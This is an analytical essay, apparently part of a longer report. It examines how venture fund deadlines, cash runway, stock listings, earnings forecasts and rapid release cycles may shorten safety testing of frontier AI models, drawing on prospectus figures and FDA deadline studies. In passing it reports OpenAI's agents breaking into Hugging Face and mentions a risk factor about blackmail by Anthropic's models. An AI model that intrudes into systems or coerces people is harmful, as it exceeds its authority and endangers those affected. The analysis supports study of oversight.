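A venture capital fund often lasts about ten years. Its managers raise money from backers such as pension funds and universities, invest most of it in the first few years, and then have to sell the holdings and return the proceeds. A fund in its second year that buys into an AI company can wait eight years for the company to list its shares or find a buyer. A fund in its eighth year has about two, unless its backers agree to an extension. The older fund's managers have a reason to push for a listing or a sale, and a successful new model makes either easier. For this pressure to shorten a model's safety testing, the managers would have to persuade the other shareholders, and the board would have to decide that this model, rather than the next one, had to be released before the listing or sale.

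A company's runway, which is how long it can operate before its cash runs out, is a shorter-term constraint. Suppose a developer has $500 million and spends $50 million a month more than it earns, giving it a ten-month runway. If raising money takes four months and investors want to see the new model first, the developer has to release it by the end of month six. If training is due to finish at the end of month five, about four weeks remain for testing, and a three-week overrun would reduce that to one. With $1.5 billion, the developer would have a thirty-month runway and could launch three weeks late instead. A week's delay would have little effect on the poorer developer in month two, but could put it out of business in month nine.

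Investors usually fund a young company in rounds, each meant to last until the next. Start-ups often leave a year or two between rounds, but Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 and again at about $965 billion in May, according to the Hindustan Times. Frequent rounds could mean that investors are always about to judge the newest model, or that the company can raise money whenever it likes and doesn't need to hurry for any one round. The second is probably true of a company whose valuation more than doubles in three months.

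Investors can also split a round into several payments and attach conditions to the later ones. If they promise $100 million on condition that a model is on sale by 30 June, the deadline directly limits the time for testing, whereas another week of testing would not affect a payment that depends on a data centre running.

A listed American company reports its results every three months, and analysts publish forecasts of them. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would add 10% to sales, launching it two weeks late would reduce the quarter's revenue by about $260 million, or 1.5%. That loss hardly matters over several years, but it could make the company miss a forecast it would otherwise have narrowly met. An executive worried about missing the forecast might then treat the last week of June, just before the quarter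 begins, as a fixed launch date.

None of these pressures necessarily shortens safety testing. Founders who hold most of the votes can ignore a fund that wants a quick sale. A developer can show investors an unreleased model's test results under a confidentiality agreement, so they have something to judge before a launch. And a company with popular older products keeps earning money from them while it tests a new one.

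### Ageing funds and earnings forecasts

The best evidence about investors' deadlines comes from outside frontier AI. In *VC Funds: Aging Brings Myopia* (2011), Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea argue that a fund's fixed end date distorts its managers' choices. The managers know more about their companies than outsiders do, so they cannot easily sell an unfinished project for what it is worth. As that date approaches, they may give up a good project that needs more time, or keep paying for a bad one.

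Barrot, in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (2017), compared companies by how many years their venture funds had left. Funds with more years left chose younger, earlier-stage companies, and these companies went on to add more patents. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the funds' longer horizons, because a young company may have more inventing ahead of it whoever invests in it.

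Little of this applies to the time given to safety testing, because both studies concern projects that take years. A few weeks of testing is short even compared with a fund's last year. A fund that needs to sell in two years might well prefer a product to a research programme but not care whether the product launches in March or April. Frontier developers also get much of their money from large technology companies, which don't have to return it to backers by a set date. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

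Caskey and Ozel come closer to the question in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017). They combined US workplace injury records from 2002 to 2011 with analysts' profit forecasts. They compared firms that met or just beat a forecast with firms that missed it or beat it comfortably, reasoning that the first group was more likely to have strained to reach the forecast. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in the first group. About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in a year, against one in 27 in the other firms. The first group also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending.

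Caskey and Ozel's evidence is observational, so firms that just meet their forecasts may have more injuries for other reasons, such as growing faster than they can hire. But a similar pattern is plausible in safety testing, because cutting a test saves time this quarter, while the harm may come much later or never. The link between forecasts and injuries was stronger where unions were weaker and where a firm's insurance premiums depended less on its injury record. Frontier AI developers seem closer to those firms, since outside evaluators cannot demand more time and insurers have almost no record of AI accidents on which to base premiums.

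The size of this effect cannot be used to estimate changes in AI testing time. A 10% rise in injuries cannot be converted into days cut from a test window, and injuries result from thousands of small decisions on factory floors, whereas a few executives decide when to release a frontier model. Google has been listed for over two decades, so its test windows should offer a comparison with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the figure it gave for Gemini 1.5 Pro, "a number of weeks", is too vague to use.

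### OpenAI's dated money

OpenAI has twice raised money on terms that set a deadline for restructuring the company, which was then controlled by a non-profit. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it had not restructured within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of that year. OpenAI completed it on 28 October 2025, meeting both deadlines.

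The $20 billion at risk, half the SoftBank round, was a large sum even for OpenAI. The company's operating loss for 2025 was $20.92 billion, according to leaked accounts that the newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, treats as reported rather than official. At that rate, $20 billion would have covered more than eleven months of losses, and probably longer in cash terms, since operating losses usually include staff pay in shares.

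OpenAI released o3 about two weeks after announcing the SoftBank deal, and some testers had the model for only days, but launching it earlier would not have met the deadline's condition. OpenAI needed the agreement of its partner Microsoft and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and a harmful release would have made the attorneys general harder to persuade. In its settlement with the attorneys general, OpenAI also accepted that a safety committee of its board could halt a model's release, so the deadline helped to create a formal power to delay releases. The deadline may still have made OpenAI keener to impress investors in other ways, though no public evidence connects it to a particular test.

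The company's stock listing was easier to postpone. Mint's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public. An earlier report had said the next step could come as soon as September. That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead ruled out going public in 2026, telling Fortune that it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety", as quoted in Engadget's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* (2026). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he gave the work that safety and alignment will require as a reason.

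Altman may have meant that public shareholders would make it harder to slow down. OpenAI had already said that some of its aims were probably easier to reach as a private company, according to Mint's *Amid super viral 1980s retro look ChatGPT photo prompt trend* (2026). But two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company would also have had to explain the incident to potential buyers of its shares. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a third motive, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. Altman could postpone the listing because OpenAI had other ways to raise money. A company with three months of cash left would have had to list on schedule.

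### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock listing, and it published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares, on 26 October. The blogger thezvi's reading of the prospectus notes that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion, so by the usual calculation its cash was not running out.

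The calculation leaves out what Anthropic has promised to pay for chips and data centres. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes a September draft in which the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80% of this spending either could not be cancelled or was owed regardless of use. The published terms support that share, with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom accounting for about $414 billion. Most of the remainder was for computing power from Elon Musk's xAI, and Anthropic could cancel most of that with 90 days' notice.

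The total in an amended prospectus on 2 November was $895.4 billion. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), $213.8 billion of that is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. The remaining 76% or so is firmer, a share close to that in the September draft.

Other reports give different totals, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that two of the best known are not interchangeable. The highest total, in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is more than twice the lowest.

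| Total | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | agreements since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, without cancellable or merely planned deals | Yeni Şafak |
| about $450 billion | cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, from a draft, mostly non-cancellable | the Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi |
| at least $518 billion | spending with six partners over a decade, from the September draft | CNA |
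| $542–567 billion | the $417 billion plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate of firm and potential spending together | IBTimes UK |
| $895.4 billion | purchase commitments and leases up to 2045, including cancellable and conditional ones but not the reserved Google chips | Infobae |
| $900.9 billion | Barron's figure for long-term purchase commitments and leases | Mint |

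For testing, the timing of the payments matters more than the total. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and about $69.8 billion in payments due over the next twelve months. Suppose a six-week delay to a new model cost it a tenth of its revenue for those weeks. At third-quarter sales, that would be roughly $800 million, or 0.6% of its cash and short-term investments, so Anthropic can afford another six weeks of testing.

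The contracts will be harder to pay for in the following years. Anthropic owes about $378 billion more by the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. Revenue has to grow by about 70% to match the average yearly cost of these contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reaches a similar figure using a different method, estimating that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

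A payment that Anthropic owes whether or not it launches a model should not affect whether it delays the launch another week. But the contracts make permanently losing customers much more dangerous. Training, research and internal use took about two thirds of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. If sales dropped, a developer that rented its computers by the month could cut some of that spending by training smaller models, while one with firm contracts until the 2030s has less room to do so. In the earlier model, the commitments raise φ, the share of the value lost when a rival overtakes, but hardly change the cost of waiting when no rival is close.

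Some of the money behind the contracts also has conditions. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom, at 9% interest, to cover lease payments. If it misses revenue targets in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full amount, the four extra percentage points would cost about $1.7 billion a year, or 2.5% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of the funding terms made public so far, this one could most easily affect the timing of a launch, since releasing a model late might cause Anthropic to miss a target. But Anthropic has enough cash that it would not need to skip a test to avoid the penalty. Google and AMD tie part of their funding to leases or to getting their equipment running, which a safety test would not delay.

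### What the founders can ignore

Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that adopt no similar constraints. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that the company also described its safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and the returns on them as unclear. Anthropic has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. Investor pressure could therefore cut testing short without changing a launch date, if executives gave testers less computing power and the slower tests did not finish before launch.

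CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. These disclosures are weak evidence of what the company does. Lawyers include every risk they can think of because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's has 88 entries, including one about blackmail by its own models. The passage on safety costs confirms what was already fairly clear, that Anthropic sees a possible conflict between caution and competition.

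Anthropic shareholders who want faster launches also have little power to force them. The company's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary issue. They can sell or give away up to 98% of their own stock without losing that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses a majority of the board, although The New Republic notes that Anthropic does not expect the trustees to intervene in its daily running. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the long-term benefit of humanity alongside shareholders' interests.

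The founders' control protects them from being removed, but they may still care about the share price. The company has 1.77 billion share options outstanding, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and their holders would notice a fall. It will probably need to sell more shares to pay for its data centres, and the lower the price, the more of the company it has to give up.

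Some critics believe investors' money has already changed Anthropic's behaviour. The newsletter itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, points out that Anthropic loosened its safety policy in steps, each at a higher valuation, and dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion. But Anthropic's valuation has risen for most of its existence, so almost any policy change, including a stricter one, would have come at a higher valuation than the last. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the policy was loosened because of investors' influence, tougher competition or a change of mind.

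### The share price on 30 November

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts how a stock listing could shorten testing. If OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts may decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe, and Anthropic's executives will face angry investors on the next quarterly earnings call. The executives might hurry the next release because they expect those calls.

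Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83 a share. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) puts the proceeds at $93.5 billion after the underwriting banks used their option to sell extra shares, plus $26 billion from a private sale to technology and chip companies. That is close to the cash Anthropic already had. The listing immediately lengthened Anthropic's runway considerably, though quarterly reporting may also affect its planning horizon.

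Eleven days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. The shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, whereas they should have fallen if investors punish caution.

The simplest version of the prediction failed, but a single day's price is limited evidence. Index funds, which hold every share in a given list, were due to buy Anthropic's stock that day whatever Amodei wrote, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the announcement. Funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 were not among them, because Anthropic joins that index only on 21 December. Index fund buying does not guarantee a rise. SpaceX, which owns xAI, fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 in July, according to The Standard's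 *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

It is difficult to believe that investors valued six weeks of caution as highly as the rise would imply. At the offer price, the company was worth around $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, including options and convertible notes. A gain of $14.57 a share is then worth about $260 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The stock had also been volatile from the start. It opened at $111.50 on its first day, closed at around $97, and later dropped below $83 before recovering.

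In the same announcement, Amodei called for rules that would block any company from training or deploying models beyond certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. An investor who did not care about safety might still buy the shares because such rules would hold back Anthropic's rivals. The delay also applied to the start of training, so it did not take a finished product off the market. Postponing a model that customers were waiting for could have had a different effect.

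Some evidence suggests that investors punish a developer for falling behind. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 145% to 45% between the second and third quarters, and Yeni Şafak reports that its valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion before the listing. Thezvi attributes the slow quarter partly to customers' dislike of some Claude models and to the quality of OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, investors reacted more negatively to lost ground than to an announced delay. They may accept a six-week precautionary delay from a company they believe is ahead but object to the same delay from one that has just lost customers.

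Anthropic had not yet reported a quarter as a listed company when Amodei announced the delay, so the pressure SAN describes had barely begun. A better test would compare Anthropic's testing windows before and after several earnings reports, especially for models that finish training a few weeks before a quarter ends. If the windows for those models are consistently shorter, quarterly reporting is a plausible cause.

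### Whether liability lengthens the horizon

A stock listing could also make a developer more careful. A listed company must tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if it hides a known danger and the share price falls when the danger becomes public. An executive who shortens a test against the testers' advice leaves a record that lawyers may later use in court. Anthropic has claimed in its filing that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI.

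Wealth has a similar effect. A start-up with six months of cash has little to lose from an accident, because it may close before the victims sue. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, an incident that cut the share price by a tenth would cost shareholders $150 billion, more than all the cash Anthropic held in September. In the earlier model, a developer tests for longer when it expects to bear more of the harm, so a stock listing that increased the company's share of the harm could add weeks of testing.

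But this works only for harm that reaches shareholders. If someone used a model to attack a hospital and nobody could trace the attack to the model, the developer's share price might never move. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti objects that the filing covers risks to investors and says little about risks to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to disclose the risks to investors.

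Very large harms are a problem for the opposite reason, because they would exceed what the company could pay. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so an accident that did $10 trillion of damage would cost them no more than one that did $2 trillion. Liability therefore gives a developer the strongest reason to test for accidents that are large enough to trace and small enough to pay for, such as a fraudulent transaction by a shopping agent, and much less reason to test for ones that could cause a pandemic.

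## Product cycles and launch dates

Executives and product managers, rather than shareholders, usually choose a model's release date. They plan around the launch cadence, the usual interval between releases. At the largest developers that interval is now often under two months, so a four-week test can take up more than half of it.

### How often the developers release models

Epoch AI lists release dates alongside its index of model capabilities. They give these intervals for the main models of three companies:

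| Models | Period | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | August 2025 to April 2026 | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 | May 2025 to May 2026 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | June 2025 to February 2026 | 154, 93 |

The median gap between releases was seven weeks for OpenAI, counting the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex, and a little over ten weeks for Claude Opus. Across all model sizes, Anthropic released a new model about every seven weeks between February 2025 and June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came twelve days after Opus 4.8.

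An outside evaluator that works with all three companies has to handle more frequent releases than any one of them does. Between 5 February and 9 June 2026, the companies released ten models, not counting the smallest versions. An evaluator that spent four weeks on each would have been testing about two at any time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day, so anyone testing both just before launch had to divide their staff.

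The same overlap exists inside a company. An opinion article in Savage Minds quotes Anthropic's draft prospectus as describing a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches that is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". If a new model is already in training while testers examine the current one, an extra week of testing takes people and chips away from the next model. The cycle may also get shorter. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, the published prospectus warns that AI-assisted research could improve models faster than Anthropic can develop safety measures for them.

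Testers have tended to get more time when releases were further apart. GPT-5 came out 16 weeks after o3, and METR had access to it for four weeks. GPT-5.6 came out nearly ten weeks or more after GPT-5.5, and its private red-teamers had over a month. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and SecureBio's tests took eight days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.1, and AISI had seven days. But these are four cases with different testers, and longer testing could itself lengthen the gap between releases.

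### What a late release costs

Epoch's index combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the top place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. In the earlier worked example, the best test time was only a week and a half when the lead was that short and everything was at stake.

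The danger from rivals is smaller than that figure suggests. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but the new leading model often came from the same company as the old one. Three of the five longest leads after GPT-4's ended when one OpenAI model overtook another: o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. The prospect of being overtaken by its own next model gave OpenAI no reason to cut a test short.

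A better measure is how long each leading model lasted before a rival's model scored higher. By Epoch's scores, a rival passed GPT-5 after 103 days, GPT-5 Pro after 42, Gemini 3 Pro after 23, GPT-5.2 Pro after 56, GPT-5.3 Codex after 70 and GPT-5.4 Pro after 84. No rival had passed GPT-5.5 Pro after seven weeks, when the data end. The median is therefore between eight and ten weeks, which raises the best test time in the worked example to between two and three weeks.

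Even these changes of leader can be too small for a customer to notice. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. A later version of Epoch's table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

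How much a developer loses when a rival passes it depends on whether its customers stay, and the evidence about Anthropic's customers is mixed. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, and that five customers supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers stay because Claude Code, the company's programming tool, has become part of how they build software and comply with regulations. PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to lose half its value in six to twelve months, and the obstacles to switching to last longer.

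Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in its weak third quarter of 2026, which offers a rough test of the two views. Revenue might have grown much more with better models, but it would have shrunk if falling behind meant losing everything. In the worked example, the best testing time is about seven weeks if half the value of a release is at stake and a rival typically catches up after nine weeks.

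Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, which seems to support faster releases. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know* (2026) gives a different 80% figure in its coverage of the prospectus, the share of revenue from customers who pay according to how much they use, which is unrelated to the age of the models.

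If the figure for new models is right, customers move quickly to the latest version. Most would presumably have gone on using the old version if the new one had been late, so the figure doesn't show that a delay would have made them stop paying. The 80% also covers more than one launch, because Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 within eight weeks of each other.

If a model sells for 26 weeks before its successor replaces it, and the successor's launch date is fixed, each week of delay costs at most about 4% of the model's sales. Under the earlier assumptions about testing, the best testing time is about four and a half weeks if the loss stays at 4% a week. If three quarters of the buyers would have paid for the old model instead, the loss is 1% a week and the best testing time is about ten weeks. Both times are longer than most of the testing periods developers have disclosed.

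Falling prices add somewhat to the cost of delaying a launch. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data in which the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, an average of nearly 4% a week. Prices for leading models have fallen more slowly, though Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. A price cut also applies to models that launched on time, so a delayed model loses only the sales it would have made at the old price.

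### How a launch date becomes fixed

A commitment that is hard to break can force a company to launch on a particular date, which these weekly losses alone would not do. The company may book a hall and invite journalists, or promise a customer that a model will be ready when the customer's own product goes on sale. It may also set a date for switching off an old model because it needs the chips. If the new model is late, the company has to keep the old one running or leave its users without a replacement.

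A rival's release can also determine when a company launches a model, at a point when testing is the main work left. Training takes months, so a company surprised by a competitor can respond within three weeks only by bringing forward a model that is nearly finished. GPT-5.2 appeared 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared 19 days after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, describe Opus 5.5 as an effort to keep pace with OpenAI, made after Dario Amodei had called on developers to slow the release of new capabilities. The timing of Opus 5.5 fits an accelerated launch, but it also fits one already planned for late September.

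The person who made a commitment can usually undo it. A product manager may be able to move a launch by two days, while only the chief executive can cancel a public event or disappoint a large customer. Testers generally have to persuade one of these people, and to do so late, because serious findings may come in the last week before launch. A safety body with the power to stop a launch, such as the committee of OpenAI's board, shifts the burden of persuasion to those who want to launch. It will probably be more willing to stop a launch over a clear danger than over an unfinished test.

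Companies can also wait until the tests are done before naming a date for general release. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access at the end of September 2026, and in late October thezvi described it as still in its evaluation period. An announcement like this attracts customers and investors without committing the company to a fixed period for testing. Rivals also learn what is coming, and may hurry as a result.

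### GPT-4o and its launch party

The best-documented case of a fixed launch date at an AI company is that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski of the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (2024) that the company's leaders had set the May date and that safety staff felt pressured to meet it. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

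Staff had about a week for tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was then new. These tests were supposed to determine whether the model was too dangerous to release, but they came at the end, when little time was left. The two and a half months in the earlier table refer to outside red-teaming, which began early.

OpenAI responded that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests were completed and the time was sufficient, but that the company would look for a better way of doing them. This claim is about finishing a list of tests, which a team can do in a week without having time to follow up a strange result.

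*Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (Seetharaman, Wall Street Journal, 2024) reported that safety staff worked 20-hour days before the launch of GPT-4o and had no time to check their work. An analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's August 2024 report rated GPT-4o's written persuasion just inside the "medium" level, at which the company's framework still allowed release. The rush therefore probably did not lead OpenAI to release a model that its framework prohibited, but the company seems to have learned the model's rating only after release.

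The GPT-4o launch is better evidence for the effect of a fixed date than of a short product cycle. GPT-4o came fourteen months after GPT-4, so another week of testing would have added little to that interval. But it would have put the launch after Google's conference, too late to draw attention away from it.

### The "code red" of December 2025

In early December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had impressed users, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. According to the summary of internal memos in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and its Pulse assistant so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. Teams joined daily calls, and the company encouraged employees to move temporarily to priority work.

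Safety testing is not on that list of paused projects. The pause may have helped testers a little by delaying an agent that gives medical advice, which needs a lot of testing. But engineers who moved to work on ChatGPT's speed and reliability could not also repair safeguards. The memos as summarised don't show which effect was larger.

GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. The Verge had reported that OpenAI originally planned to release it later that month but moved it forward because of the competition. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told journalists that the extra resources had helped but that the code red was not why the model came out that week.

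If the first two reports are right, OpenAI moved the launch forward by a couple of weeks at most, and the employees who objected wanted more time to improve the product. That does not show that anyone shortened a safety test. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, but an emergency is not needed to explain a gap that short at OpenAI. Three months later, GPT-5.4 came 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex. The dates on which testers received GPT-5.2 would be better evidence about its testing than the memos are.

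### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Researchers have measured the effect of fixed dates much more carefully in drug regulation. Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency aims to finish most reviews by set deadlines. A reviewer who is still unsure about a drug on the last day has to approve it, send it back or miss the target.

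*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals piled up in the weeks before the FDA's drug-review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). They also had 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind (1.2 to 20.5), and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one form of the drug (1.5 to 7.5).

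The intervals are very wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn, so moving a handful of cases from one group to the other could change the result. FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that the association was no longer statistically significant after correction. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and maintained that drugs approved close to the deadline still had more safety problems. The odds ratio of 5.5 is therefore a very uncertain estimate of the size of the effect.

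A later study by Carpenter and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. It also examined records from the FDA's advisory committees and found signs that deadlines interfered with discussion late in the review and with how the agency communicated risks. Similarly, when training a frontier model takes longer than planned, the delay can interfere with the last steps of testing.

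Another possible explanation is that drugs with puzzling trial results take longer to review, which makes them more likely to reach the deadline, and that they might cause more harm however long the reviewers took. Evidence from ordinary calendar dates, such as the end of a month, helps test this explanation because those dates don't affect how puzzling a drug's trial results are.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals in several countries rise in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had significantly more reports of side effects, including hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The pattern was strongest among the drugs approved fastest. No formal quota required the regulators to finish by these dates, but they seem to have been trying to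 clear pending work before them.

This study is also limited, because companies might time their applications around the calendar, and reports of side effects depend on how many people take a drug and whether their doctors report them. Still, the two lines of research have different weaknesses and similar results, which makes it fairly likely that deadlines made reviews worse.

It is harder to say how much of this applies to AI. A fixed date should be more dangerous at an AI developer, which judges its own product and profits from launching it, than at the FDA, which gains nothing from a drug's sales and can miss some of its target dates. But a developer can also change a model's safeguards or withdraw access the day after release, whereas a drug is finished when the reviewers approve it. This helps when somebody reports a jailbreak, but hardly at all when a criminal has already used the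 model to design a weapon. The drug studies support the claim that dates affect the quality of a review, but they don't support any particular estimate of days or accidents in AI.

### Smaller and more frequent releases

Frequent releases could also make testing easier. If each model differs only slightly from the last, testers already know how it tends to fail and can reuse their old tests. A product team with frequent release dates should also find it easier to delay a model, because missing a date matters less. Suppose a company releases only on fixed dates and loses 2% of a model's value for each week of delay. Missing a date costs 14% of that value if the next date is seven weeks away, and about half if it is six months away.

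OpenAI's recent releases show a problem with this argument. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and the next four models gained 3.9, 2.1, 0.4 and 2.4 points. Although no single step looks dramatic, the five releases together gained 8.6 points in under nine months, more than the 7.3 points between o1 and GPT-5. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could make a large change over several releases without ever running a full set of tests.

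Developers can keep small updates from adding up unnoticed by measuring changes from the last model that had a full assessment. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy did this, requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from other methods. Such a rule still allows short tests for small updates. It works less well for a dangerous ability that appears suddenly, because a small gain in general skill might let a model finish an attack it could previously only partly complete.

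Frequent releases also mean that a slow test can finish after the model has been replaced. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 after seven weeks, so a two-month search like the one that exposed some of GPT-4's dangers would have ended after GPT-5.5 went on sale. The result would still be useful if the newer model shared the problem, but somebody would have to check. Testers also need time to prepare for each model. If they need three days to set up access and learn how a model behaves, that is about a tenth of a four-week window and nearly half of a one-week window.

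Short product cycles are safest when slow tests continue from one release to the next and a bad result can stop the next model's release. If it can't, the testers will always be reporting on a model the company has already replaced.

Frequent releases can also make it easier for a company to drop one altogether. If a model slips by two months and its successor is two months away, there may be little reason to launch it. Google shelved its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, kept releasing its smaller Flash models, and moved on to Gemini 4. That decision is not evidence of longer safety testing, because a company may equally drop a model that is too weak or too expensive to run. A delay for safety is easier to identify when the company gives the reason. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express'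 *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

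## Electoral terms and the political calendar

In the earlier worked example, an official with a four-year term tests for 13 weeks, the same as an investor who wants a 30% annual return. Unlike the official in the example, a real one may not bear all the expected harm of a careless release. The drawbacks of prevention, such as a delayed launch or an angry employer, come during the term, while the accident it prevents might have happened years later, when somebody else was in office.

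Suppose the harm from a bad release arrives after four years on average, at a constant rate. An official with one year left would be in office for about 22% of that harm. If nothing else in the example changes, the best test time falls from 13 weeks to seven, which is still longer than any test window in the earlier table since the start of 2025. If the guesses are roughly right, even a short-sighted official should want more testing than the companies do.

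### What voters reward

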